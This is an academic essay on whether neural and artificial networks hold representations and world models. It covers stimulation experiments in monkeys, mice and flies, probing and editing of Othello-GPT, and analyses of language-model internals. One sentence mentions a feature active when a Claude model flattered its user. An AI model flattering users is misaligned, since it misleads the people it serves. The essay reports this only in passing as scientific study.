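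Decoding can also succeed when it assumes the wrong format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which numbers written in binary could be decoded from features of their decimal form, because each binary number corresponds to one decimal number. Someone who knew only that the decoding worked might wrongly conclude that the system represented numbers in decimal.

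Decoding is more informative when it is linked to behaviour. In another scanning study, people judged shapes, and two parts of the visual system carried information about the type of shape. Only one part carried clearer information when people answered correctly, which suggests that they relied on that part. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because an area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source of it. Ruling out that possibility requires intervening in the brain.

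### Changing what a monkey sees

MT was a good place to try this because neurons there that respond most strongly to the same direction of motion lie together in columns. A weak current through one electrode therefore activates many cells that respond to, say, upward motion.

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated motion-sensitive cells in monkeys watching a cloud of dots. Some of the dots moved together, either in the direction the cells preferred or in the opposite direction, and the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters switched on the current in a random half of the trials, but they rewarded the monkey only when it was right about the dots, so it had no incentive to follow the current.

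The same researchers published a larger set of results in 1992. The current had a statistically significant effect on the monkeys' choices in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 it made them choose the cells' preferred direction more often. If it had merely confused the monkeys, we would expect the shift to go the other way about half the time.

*Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) adds two other findings. The activity of MT neurons is closely related to how well monkeys judge motion, and chemically inactivating the area severely impairs those judgments while leaving other visual judgments intact. The activity therefore carries information about motion that the monkeys use. The experiments also produce errors that are best explained by representation. When a monkey reports upward motion though the dots are moving down, the claim that its MT activity represents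 upward motion explains the report better than the claim that something disturbed its brain.

The evidence about structure is less direct. When monkeys had only two targets to choose from, the current might have just biased them towards one. In 2002 Nichols and Newsome let monkeys report any direction around a full circle. When the dots moved one way and the stimulated cells preferred a moderately different direction, the monkeys tended to report a direction in between. Later stages of the brain therefore seem to combine the cells' signals according to how the directions are related, though this doesn't show that the arrangement of the columns matters.

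These experiments do not show whether the activity represents the movement of things in the world or of light across the retina, because the two occurred together.

### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that 8 of the 76 cells they recorded in the hippocampus of rats fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of a platform and facing a particular way. Researchers have since found such cells, called place cells, in many animals. A set of them can cover a whole room, so an experimenter can tell where the rat is by which cells are firing. Such decoding doesn't show whether the rat itself uses the cells to tell where it is.

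Place cells also fire when the rat is standing still. In a burst lasting perhaps a tenth of a second, cells for a series of places fire one after another, as if the rat were running through them. In an experiment that Pfeiffer and Foster published in 2013, rats in an open arena with 36 wells alternated between looking for food at an unpredictable well and returning to a goal well, which changed each day. According to the review *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, most trips to the goal combined a start and an end that the rat had not combined before. Yet when the rat was away from the goal, its place cells tended to fire in sequences that began where it was and ended at the goal, which wouldn't have happened if the cells were only repeating past runs.

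If the rat uses these sequences to plan, it resembles the four-room robot, which lets activity spread along its internal links before it sets off. But the sequences could also accompany planning that happens elsewhere in the brain. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that, in a similar task, rats could still take new routes to the goal while a drug temporarily silenced their hippocampus. They may have relied on landmarks or kept track of their own movements.

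This result means that we can't infer from the sequences alone that the rat was following them. It is also awkward for the view that a representation must be indispensable. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) requires that, without the representation, the animal can't do what the representation enables. That seems too strict for a brain with several ways to navigate, since a driver who can get home by the map or by the signposts still uses the map on the days she looks at it.

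Comparing correct trials with errors could help show whether neural activity represents the world. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, rats had to remember where they had just found a reward. As they learned, their place cell sequences extended further ahead of them on both correct and error trials. So how far the sequences extended doesn't explain the errors, though the sequences on the two kinds of trial differed in other ways.

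The most direct evidence of use comes from Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. They fixed each mouse's head in place and let it run along a 2-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, the mouse had to stop in an unmarked reward zone, wait 3 seconds and lick at least three times. The trial ended if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the far wall. The mice succeeded 61 per cent of the time.

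The researchers could watch about 600 hippocampal cells at once, typically including around 140 place cells. They had also made the cells sensitive to light. They picked out cells of one type and, in each trial, activated them for one second when the mouse reached the middle of the track.

| Cells activated mid-track | Licking at that point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | Increased | Decreased |
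| Place cells for the start of the track | No increase | Increased |
| Cells that were not place cells | No increase | No significant change |
| None | No increase | No significant change |

On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded to the light, but that was enough to make mice lick in the wrong place. The number of cells can't explain this, because the researchers activated more cells when they targeted non-place cells.

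The reward-zone cells could simply have triggered licking, but the results for the start-of-track cells are harder to explain this way. Although the light had gone off by the time the mice reached the reward zone, they were more likely to run past it, or to stop there without licking in time. We would expect this if they took themselves to be further back than they were. The effect is modest and comes from only seven mice, but it is a good example of misrepresentation whose content was chosen by an experimenter.

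There is also some evidence that the map formed by place cells has structure. Activating place cells suppressed other place cells, but activating cells that were not place cells did not. Robinson and colleagues suggest that place cells compete with other members of the same map. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, points out that neighbouring place cells need not represent neighbouring places, so the map would have to lie in how the cells affect one another rather than in where they are.

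### The fly's compass

A fruit fly tracks which way it is facing with a ring of cells near the centre of its brain. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed these cells through a microscope while a fly, held by the head, walked on a floating ball. When the fly turned the ball, the scene around it turned too.

The ring has 16 wedges, and at any moment the activity was concentrated in a few neighbouring ones. This bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned, shifting about four wedges for a quarter-turn. In the dark, the bump kept following the fly's turns, but errors built up and it drifted away from the true heading. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump stayed where it was.

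Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate wedges on another part of the ring. A new bump formed there and the original disappeared. The new bump remained after the light went off, then moved with the fly's turns as the old one had. This seems to happen because active wedges excite their neighbours and suppress the rest, so the ring can hold only one bump at a time. Other work from 2017 found cells that become more active when the fly turns left or right and push the bump in one direction or the other.

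These experiments don't show that the fly steers by the bump. Jonathan Green and colleagues tested that in 2019 with flies walking straight at a fixed angle to a bright bar. When the experimenters shifted the bump, the flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring it back to its earlier position. They turned off course because the shifted bump misrepresented their heading. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues identified cells that mark the direction the fly is trying to go, and others that compare this direction with the bump and produce a signal to turn.

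The fly meets all four conditions more clearly than the monkey or the mouse. The bump carries information about heading, the fly steers by it, and the bump can be wrong. Its structure also matters, unlike that of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's thermostat, whose internal shapes could be rearranged without making a difference. If we rearranged the fly's wedges so that neighbours no longer stood for neighbouring headings, the turning cells would push the bump to the wrong place, and the fly would lose track of its heading in the dark.

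But the ring tracks only a single angle, not food, walls or other flies, so it is at most a small part of a world model.

### Whether anyone has observed a neural representation

Thomson and Piccinini, a neuroscientist and a philosopher, think that results like these should end the argument over whether neural representations exist. They compare it with a nineteenth-century dispute about whether nerve fibres form one continuous net or belong to separate cells. Better stains and microscopes settled that dispute, and nobody now regards neurons as hypothetical. Neuroscientists also began by assuming that representations must exist. According to Thomson and Piccinini, neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate them.

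On one account, the signals in a sensory representation must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must go with similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. Signals in visual area MT meet these conditions, and so do some signals about things that are no longer there. In one task, a spot flashes on a screen and a monkey must wait several seconds before looking at where it was. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex keep firing during the wait, each for its own part of the screen.

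This firing might only prepare the eyes to move, so on some trials the experimenters had the monkeys look in the opposite direction from the spot. In 59 per cent of the cells, activity depended on where the spot had been, and in 25 per cent it depended on where the monkey was about to look. Damage to the area made monkeys worse at looking towards remembered spots, but they could still look at visible ones. Unlike Brooks's robots, the monkeys couldn't check the world again, because the screen was blank.

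Drayson, in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disputes with good reason the claim that experiments give us access to representations independently of theory. An electrode records firing, and it takes a theory to say that the firing is about motion. Thomson and Piccinini supply such a theory themselves. By their definition, a state represents motion only if the system has the function of producing it to carry that information, and nobody can observe that function directly. Egan could accept every result from MT and still say that "motion" is a gloss. The experiments do rule out the view that the activity is a mere by-product, but they can't show which theory correctly explains what makes it about something.

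The philosopher Marco Facchin replied directly to their title. Facchin (2023), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed a *structural* representation in a brain. He adopts a strict definition from Gładziejewski. A single vehicle must have parts that correspond one to one with parts of its target, and one relation among the parts must match one relation in the target. The match must guide action, even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, and the system must be able to detect errors. Facchin looks for such a vehicle at three scales:

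- The response of a single neuron has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of anything.
- The layout of a brain map makes no difference to behaviour, much as Artiga suggested about the primary visual cortex. Most neurons also respond to several things, so the mapping isn't one to one.
- The full range of patterns that an area can produce may well mirror a range of stimuli. But the patterns occur at different times, so they can't be parts of one vehicle.

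His argument about layout is convincing, and it draws on an experiment in which rats received signals from infrared sensors through the part of the brain that maps the body. Some had the front sensor wired to the area for the head, and others had the sensors wired in a scrambled order. All of them learned to use the sensors, though the scrambled groups took longer. Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study for the opposite purpose, because scrambling the connections *after* a rat had learned to use them left it disoriented. Both findings make sense if rats rely on a stable link between each sensor and certain cells, wherever those cells are in the map.

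The other two arguments are weaker for place cells. Facchin accepts that what matters there is which cells activate which, not where the cells are. He objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so no cell stands for just one place. A newer experiment, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, strengthens this objection. It found that the sequences of activity in an animal's hippocampus in the three seconds before it set off depended on where it was about to go, so place cells also carry information about destinations.

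A cell that responds to several things can still have a particular function. Robinson and colleagues chose cells only by where on the track they fired. Those cells presumably responded to other things too, but activating them changed behaviour as we would expect from the locations where they fired.

The argument about time doesn't seem decisive either. The cells in a sequence fire one after another, but the connections that produce the sequence all exist at once, like the links in the four-room robot. Facchin answers that the brain stores many things in the same connections, so no set of them corresponds neatly to one environment. This is a fair point about the hippocampus, where the same cells take part in maps of many rooms.

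It is much less of a problem for the fly, which Facchin doesn't discuss. The wedges exist side by side, and in a given scene each corresponds to one range of headings. The bump can be in only one place at a time, but the same is true of a compass needle. The fly can also correct errors, because a visible landmark can pull a drifting bump back into alignment. It least clearly meets the condition about acting when the target has no influence on the vehicle, because a fly always has a heading, and even in the dark its turns keep moving the bump. The bump guides the fly without following its real direction only when an experimenter shifts the bump.

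Facchin also allows a looser sense of "structural representation", in which a *set* of vehicles mirrors a set of things and each vehicle gets its content from its place in the set. He thinks such representations are widespread. This sense is close to Shea's definition, once we add that the system exploits the match. So Facchin's conclusion is mainly a problem for philosophers who need the shape of a single vehicle to explain how content can be a cause, and it doesn't show that rats lack maps in Shea's sense.

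He ends by suggesting, in his opponents' favour, that structural representations might turn up in activity that the brain produces spontaneously, without a stimulus. He mostly leaves such activity aside because, he says, we have no way to connect it with what it might be about. But researchers can make this connection for place cells. They learn which place goes with each cell while the rat is running, then use this to read the sequences in which the cells fire while it is at rest.

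Nobody has yet shown that rats depend on the structure of those sequences when they plan. The decisive experiment would be like cutting one link in the four-room robot and correctly predicting its detour. The tools for this are improving. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, researchers used light to activate single cells in mice whenever the animal reached a chosen point on a virtual track. About 20 repetitions were enough to induce new place fields. If researchers could use this method to tie enough cells to the wrong place, and the animal then planned a route that would be right only if the altered map were accurate, it would be very hard to deny that the animal had been using a map.

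## What reading and editing the activations of artificial networks shows

Researchers can alter the internal states of an artificial network much more easily than those of a mouse. They can record every unit, change any of them by any amount, and run the same input again. But they still have to decide what would count as finding a representation.

### Two tests for a representation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. She requires that the pattern carry information about the property, that the model use this information in its task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares these criteria with its own criteria for belief.

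Suppose a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "are". If a probe can detect from the activations that the subject is plural, the activations carry information about the subject. Researchers might then change the activations until the probe's output is "singular". If the model now continues with "is", it was using the pattern that the probe detected, and it chose the wrong verb because that pattern now wrongly indicates a singular subject.

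Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the criterion about error. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with its north pointing south will reliably get lost, so accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. Yetman instead requires that the state help produce robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that doesn't depend on small details of the situation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the capacity for error is a standard for judging theories of content rather than something that determines content. The dispute makes little difference in experiments, because an edit that makes a state wrong also tests whether the network uses it.

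Li and colleagues define a world model more formally. In their example of the robot vacuum, *w* is the state of the real living room, and a camera turns it into an input, α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into commands for the motors. The world model is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. We can work out this position from the room itself, using a function φ, or read it from the activations with a probe, g. The activations contain the world model if both methods give the same answer for every state of the room:

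g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Like any probe, g has to be simple, and so does φ. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input. If the robot's input already included its coordinates, finding them in the activations would tell us nothing about the network.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. If engineers train a network to announce its position, its activations will obviously contain that position.
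- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, such as which way the robot turns.

An internal model can affect what a network does without determining all of it. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed the neuron's activity at one value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote unfavourable ones. The neuron controlled the tone of the text but generally didn't determine the next character.

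### Othello-GPT

The best-known example of a world model in an artificial network comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the disc just placed and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves so far shows which squares are occupied, but to work out the colours you have to follow every change.

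In 2022, Kenneth Li and his colleagues reported training a network, Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move from lists of moves in Othello games. They trained one version on about 140,000 real games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, and each square was just one of 60 symbols. The version trained on random games predicted a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

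The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) gives the probes' error rates as 26.2 per cent on an untrained network with random settings and 1.7 per cent on the trained one.

The researchers also edited the activations. For example, they could change a pattern that a probe read as a black disc on a certain square until the probe read it as a white one. The network then predicted moves that better suited the edited board. It now represented a position that the moves in its input had not produced, much as the mice with artificially activated place cells seemed to think they were further back on the track.

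This evidence was weakened by the fact that the probes were small neural networks and might have been computing part of the board state themselves. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that this was because Othello-GPT labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right more than 99 per cent of the time from the end of the fourth of the network's eight layers. Edits based on these probes also changed the network's moves.

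To see why colour was so hard to read, suppose that one number in the activations is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then produces +1 before each of black's moves and −1 before each of white's. A probe for colour would have to multiply this number by another that marks whose turn it is, but the probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't multiply two of them together. A probe for "mine" can read the number directly.

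The network labels discs as "mine" and "theirs", which suits its task better than labelling them by colour. The rules are the same for both players, so the network needs only one set of rules instead of one for black and another for white.

### How the network uses the board

Earlier research suggested that Othello-GPT first updates its record of the board and then uses that record to find legal moves. Singh and colleagues studied how the network works out its moves from the board. They found that short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. A neuron might respond, for example, when one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is the opponent's and the one after that is the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move.

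They then silenced the neurons that respond to one such pattern. They tested positions where this pattern made a square legal and positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Outside the middle of the board, the network's probability for the square fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other mechanisms must also contribute.

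This is some evidence that the network exploits a structural correspondence, because these neurons combine the states of squares that lie in a line on the board. But they do so through many separate rules, each for particular squares, and no single neuron applies the rule of Othello across the whole board. Li and colleagues allow for this, because real networks satisfy their equations only approximately and so can combine a world model with brittle rules of thumb.

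Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. When the models were trained on all the random games, each one's best guess was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When they were trained on the real games, the error rates were 3 to 14 per cent for one move and 22 to 37 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align one model's activations with another's, and they regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. It seems weaker than the edits, though, because models trained on the same lists of moves might resemble one another whatever they learn, whereas the edits test whether the board in particular affects the models' predictions.

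Another experiment suggests that networks trained to predict the next move keep track of the board partly because this helps them predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, which adapts the network's processing of each move only to the prediction that immediately follows, not to later ones. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic network. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that agents need a model for distant goals but not necessarily for the next step. But the myopic network was also less stable in training and never performed as well, so it may simply have learned less of everything.

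In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether the activations also reflect the rules by giving Othello-GPT games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones and identify why a move was illegal: the square was occupied, the move trapped no discs, or it would have been legal only for the other player. Illegal moves also tended to change the activations by an unusual amount. A score based on this was higher for a random illegal move than for a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing these activations would make the network break a rule, so their evidence about the rules comes only from reading activations, as the evidence about the board did before researchers tried editing them.

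### What the input already gives away

The low error rate of the first Othello probes looks impressive beside the rate for an untrained network. But the list of moves already reveals a lot about the board, and an untrained network may be a poor guide to how much. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with two reference points. The floor F is the score we can reach from simple facts about the input, without using the network at all. The ceiling C is the highest score that the full input allows. If the probe scores R, then it recovers this share of the gap between them:

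U = (R − F) / (C − F)

For Othello, Garg's floor uses a record of which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, ignoring every change of colour. It gives the right answer for 80 per cent of squares. The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent, which is below the floor, so U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3. For "mine" and "theirs", the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe scored 99 per cent, recovering 92 per cent of the gap when calculated from unrounded scores. That result is hard to explain unless the network tracks the changes of colour.

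Probes on the untrained network in the original experiment got about 74 per cent of squares right. This is below Garg's floor, so the comparison made the board seem harder to work out from the moves than it is. The original result still holds up fairly well, because probes on the trained network were 98.3 per cent accurate, which closes roughly nine-tenths of the gap between Garg's floor for colours and perfect accuracy. Garg's own nonlinear probe closed only 45 per cent of the gap, but it was trained on fewer positions.

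Garg's floor resembles Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned, but it measures how far the network goes beyond its input. The ceiling matters when the input doesn't determine the answer. In another experiment, Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier data. The score for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, but the networks represented the quantity no worse than before. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered a slightly larger share of the gap between floor and ceiling, 82 per cent instead of 78.

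Garg also re-examined a well-known claim that language models represent space and time. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had given the names of places, people and works to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to estimate coordinates and dates from the activations. Some names make this easy, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which includes the state. Garg therefore calculated a floor, which is the score for estimates made from the spelling of the names alone. The scores below are for the largest model, and a score of 1 means a perfect estimate.

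| What the probe estimated | Floor from spelling | Probe's score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

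The claim about geography holds up for the world and the United States but not for New York City, where a smaller version of Llama-2 scored below the floor. Many of the New York place names include a borough or a number, which the probe may have been using.

Li and colleagues have a different worry about the geographical results, which is that simple counts of which words occur near one another in a large text corpus already contain a rough linear map of the world. A language model might have picked up this map without doing anything sophisticated. Garg's floor doesn't address this, because it measures only the information in the name. But the counts aren't in the name either, so the model must have stored something like them during training. The model of the world therefore seems to be learned if the "input" is the name, but perhaps not if the input is all the training text.

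Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in the activations of language models that separates true statements from false ones. Garg found that, for statements comparing two numbers, wording alone could predict truth with about 98 per cent accuracy, so success on those statements reveals little about the model. But probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons were right 97 per cent of the time on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number comparisons did no better than chance on the translations.

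Some directions carry over less well. When the researchers trained a probe only on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one is smaller, it was right 7 per cent of the time for one model and 55 per cent for a bigger one. Because 7 per cent is far below chance, that probe must have found something systematic other than truth. It may have found whether the first number is larger, which makes a statement true in the first set and false in the second. The "larger than" statements couldn't separate this from truth, just as the experiment in which every ripe apple was red couldn't separate ripeness from colour. Training on both kinds of statement does separate them, and the probes that worked on the translations were trained that way.

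Like any method based on decoding alone, Garg's can't show whether a network uses what a probe finds, so edits are still necessary.

### Changing one step in a chain of reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how the model produced this answer.

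Single neurons in such models often do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million units of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers traced which units affected which and used the result to predict what would happen if they changed the original model:

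- When they suppressed the units for Dallas, the activity for Texas fell, and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the units that lead the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
- When they suppressed the units for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found using the same sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

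The last result is the most informative, because it is hard to see why the model would output "Sacramento" unless the later steps use the altered state as the answer to "which state?". The researchers also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model seems to reason and rely on memory at once. They warn that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present their successes.

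*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies this kind of test many times to models that reason in a series of hidden states instead of writing out their steps. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, much as two sums can add the same last number to different running totals. They then copied the activations from one problem into the other. At the start of the hidden reasoning, this changed the answer in 98.7 per cent of cases, and in 90.1 per cent the new answer was the other problem's. By the fifth hidden step, copying produced the other problem's answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases. The same information can therefore lose almost all its effect on the answer within a few steps.

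*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the approach to models that answer questions about images. Given an image of the Canadian flag, a model answered a question about the capital with "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers edited only the components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". The full test covered 40 cases, and the edits didn't always have the intended effect. When the researchers edited the components to change Denmark to Jamaica for a question about airport codes, the answer changed from "CPH" (Copenhagen) to "SIN" (Singapore) instead of "KIN" (Kingston). The edit clearly changed a state the model was using, but it didn't produce a clean representation of Jamaica. Editing the components for the capital as well gave the researchers better control.

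### Concepts or whole propositions

Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as *Texas* or *the Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, which can be true or false. He argues that we need to know which propositions a system represents. For example, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in an AI system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

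Most current methods find concepts. One of the best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's activations using a very large number of units, few of which are active at once. In 2024 Anthropic used one to find a unit in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But the unit doesn't show what Claude takes to be true of the bridge. Some units may not correspond to concepts at all. For example, one was active when the model was flattering its user, which a model can do without representing flattery.

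Chalmers counts Othello-GPT as evidence that a network can represent propositions, because "there is a black tile on e4" is true or false. But he notes that such probes don't use a proposition's parts. With a separate probe for each square, we can't tell whether the network combines one state for e4 with another for "mine" or has a different state for every combination. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) addresses this question with probes that treat the square and the disc's owner as separate concepts.

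Combining concepts correctly is harder when several things of the same kind are present. The sentence "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" activates the same four concepts as "Greg lives in France and Anna lives in Italy". Feng and colleagues found that the activations for a person and a country that belong together share values in a particular part of the activation space. A probe that read those values could match each person to a country and assemble propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

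Other edits suggest that the information a language model stores is less like a belief than it first appears. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave other answers that fitted the change, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally make the connection in either direction.

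A representation doesn't need to have the structure of a sentence. Chalmers allows for "generalized" propositional attitudes, which include map-like states, because a map can also be accurate or inaccurate. On this view, Othello-GPT can represent a whole board even if nothing inside it resembles the sentence "there is a black tile on e4". The links in the four-room robot could also be representations without resembling sentences.

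A complete list of the propositions a system represents would leave out its attitudes to them, such as belief and desire. A robot might have an internal state for "I am at the charger" because it has arrived there or because it is trying to get there. Probes are better suited to finding the first kind of state, because researchers can train them on records of where the robot was but usually have no independent record of its goals. Chalmers thinks that goals have to be identified at least partly by what they do. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. The fruit fly's heading cells and goal cells both carry information about an angle, but they play different roles in its behavior, since the fly turns to bring its heading into line with its goal.

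## Whether an artificial network's errors show that it has no world model

Othello-GPT hardly ever picks an illegal move, so its behaviour gives no reason to doubt that it represents the board internally. Other networks do well at a task but fail when someone changes it slightly. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes a network that learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at a wall of bricks. When researchers changed the height of the paddle by a few pixels, which a person who had learned the game would barely have noticed, the network's performance plummeted.

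Sceptics about world models cite failures like this one. They argue that a system that represented the paddle, the ball and the bricks could cope with a slightly higher paddle. This network couldn't, so it had probably learned only which move to make for each arrangement of pixels. That is plausible for Breakout. But the argument assumes that a system with a good model will use it well, and even a driver with an accurate map takes wrong turns if she loses her place on it.

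### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made the sceptical case with networks that give directions. They used records of taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N, NW, E". They trained networks built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next item in the list. They did not give the networks the map. One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

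All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes produced by the shortest-route network were the shortest. Probes could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues had good reason to distrust the test of legal turns, because a program can score well on it without keeping track of the world's state. Suppose Connect-4 is played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only much later in which moves are legal.

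So another test used longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection and its destination is the same, any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. On whether their predictions followed this rule, the random-walk network scored 0.5 out of 1 and the other two scored 0.1 or less.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They took 6,400 of its routes and followed real streets for as long as they could, adding new ones where a route needed them. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions, such as "north-west" streets that headed east, and streets that would have to pass above others. They argued that a few random mistakes couldn't explain this, because adding such mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

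Finally, they forced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's chosen turns with the legal turns it rated least likely.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Valid routes: shortest-route network | Valid routes: altered-length network | Valid routes: random-walk network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
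| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2025, Quanta Magazine still cited the study as an example of networks giving nearly perfect directions without having a coherent model of the streets.

### A faithful map inside the network

A year later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map.

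The researchers began by averaging the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracting the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the activation space. On new rides, they located the taxi by finding the closest average. This method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of the intersections.

To find out whether the network used these directions, the researchers changed the taxi's position in the activations but left the input unchanged. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so that the right move is east. The researchers subtract the direction for that intersection and add the direction for the one a block south of the destination. If the network relies on the encoded position, it should now go north. In 200 such cases, it chose the move that suited the new position 93 per cent of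 the time. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the directions for random intersections.

The network also encodes which streets join which intersections. When the researchers added the direction for one intersection and then gave the network a move, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets. The correct direction was among the five that grew most for 93 per cent.

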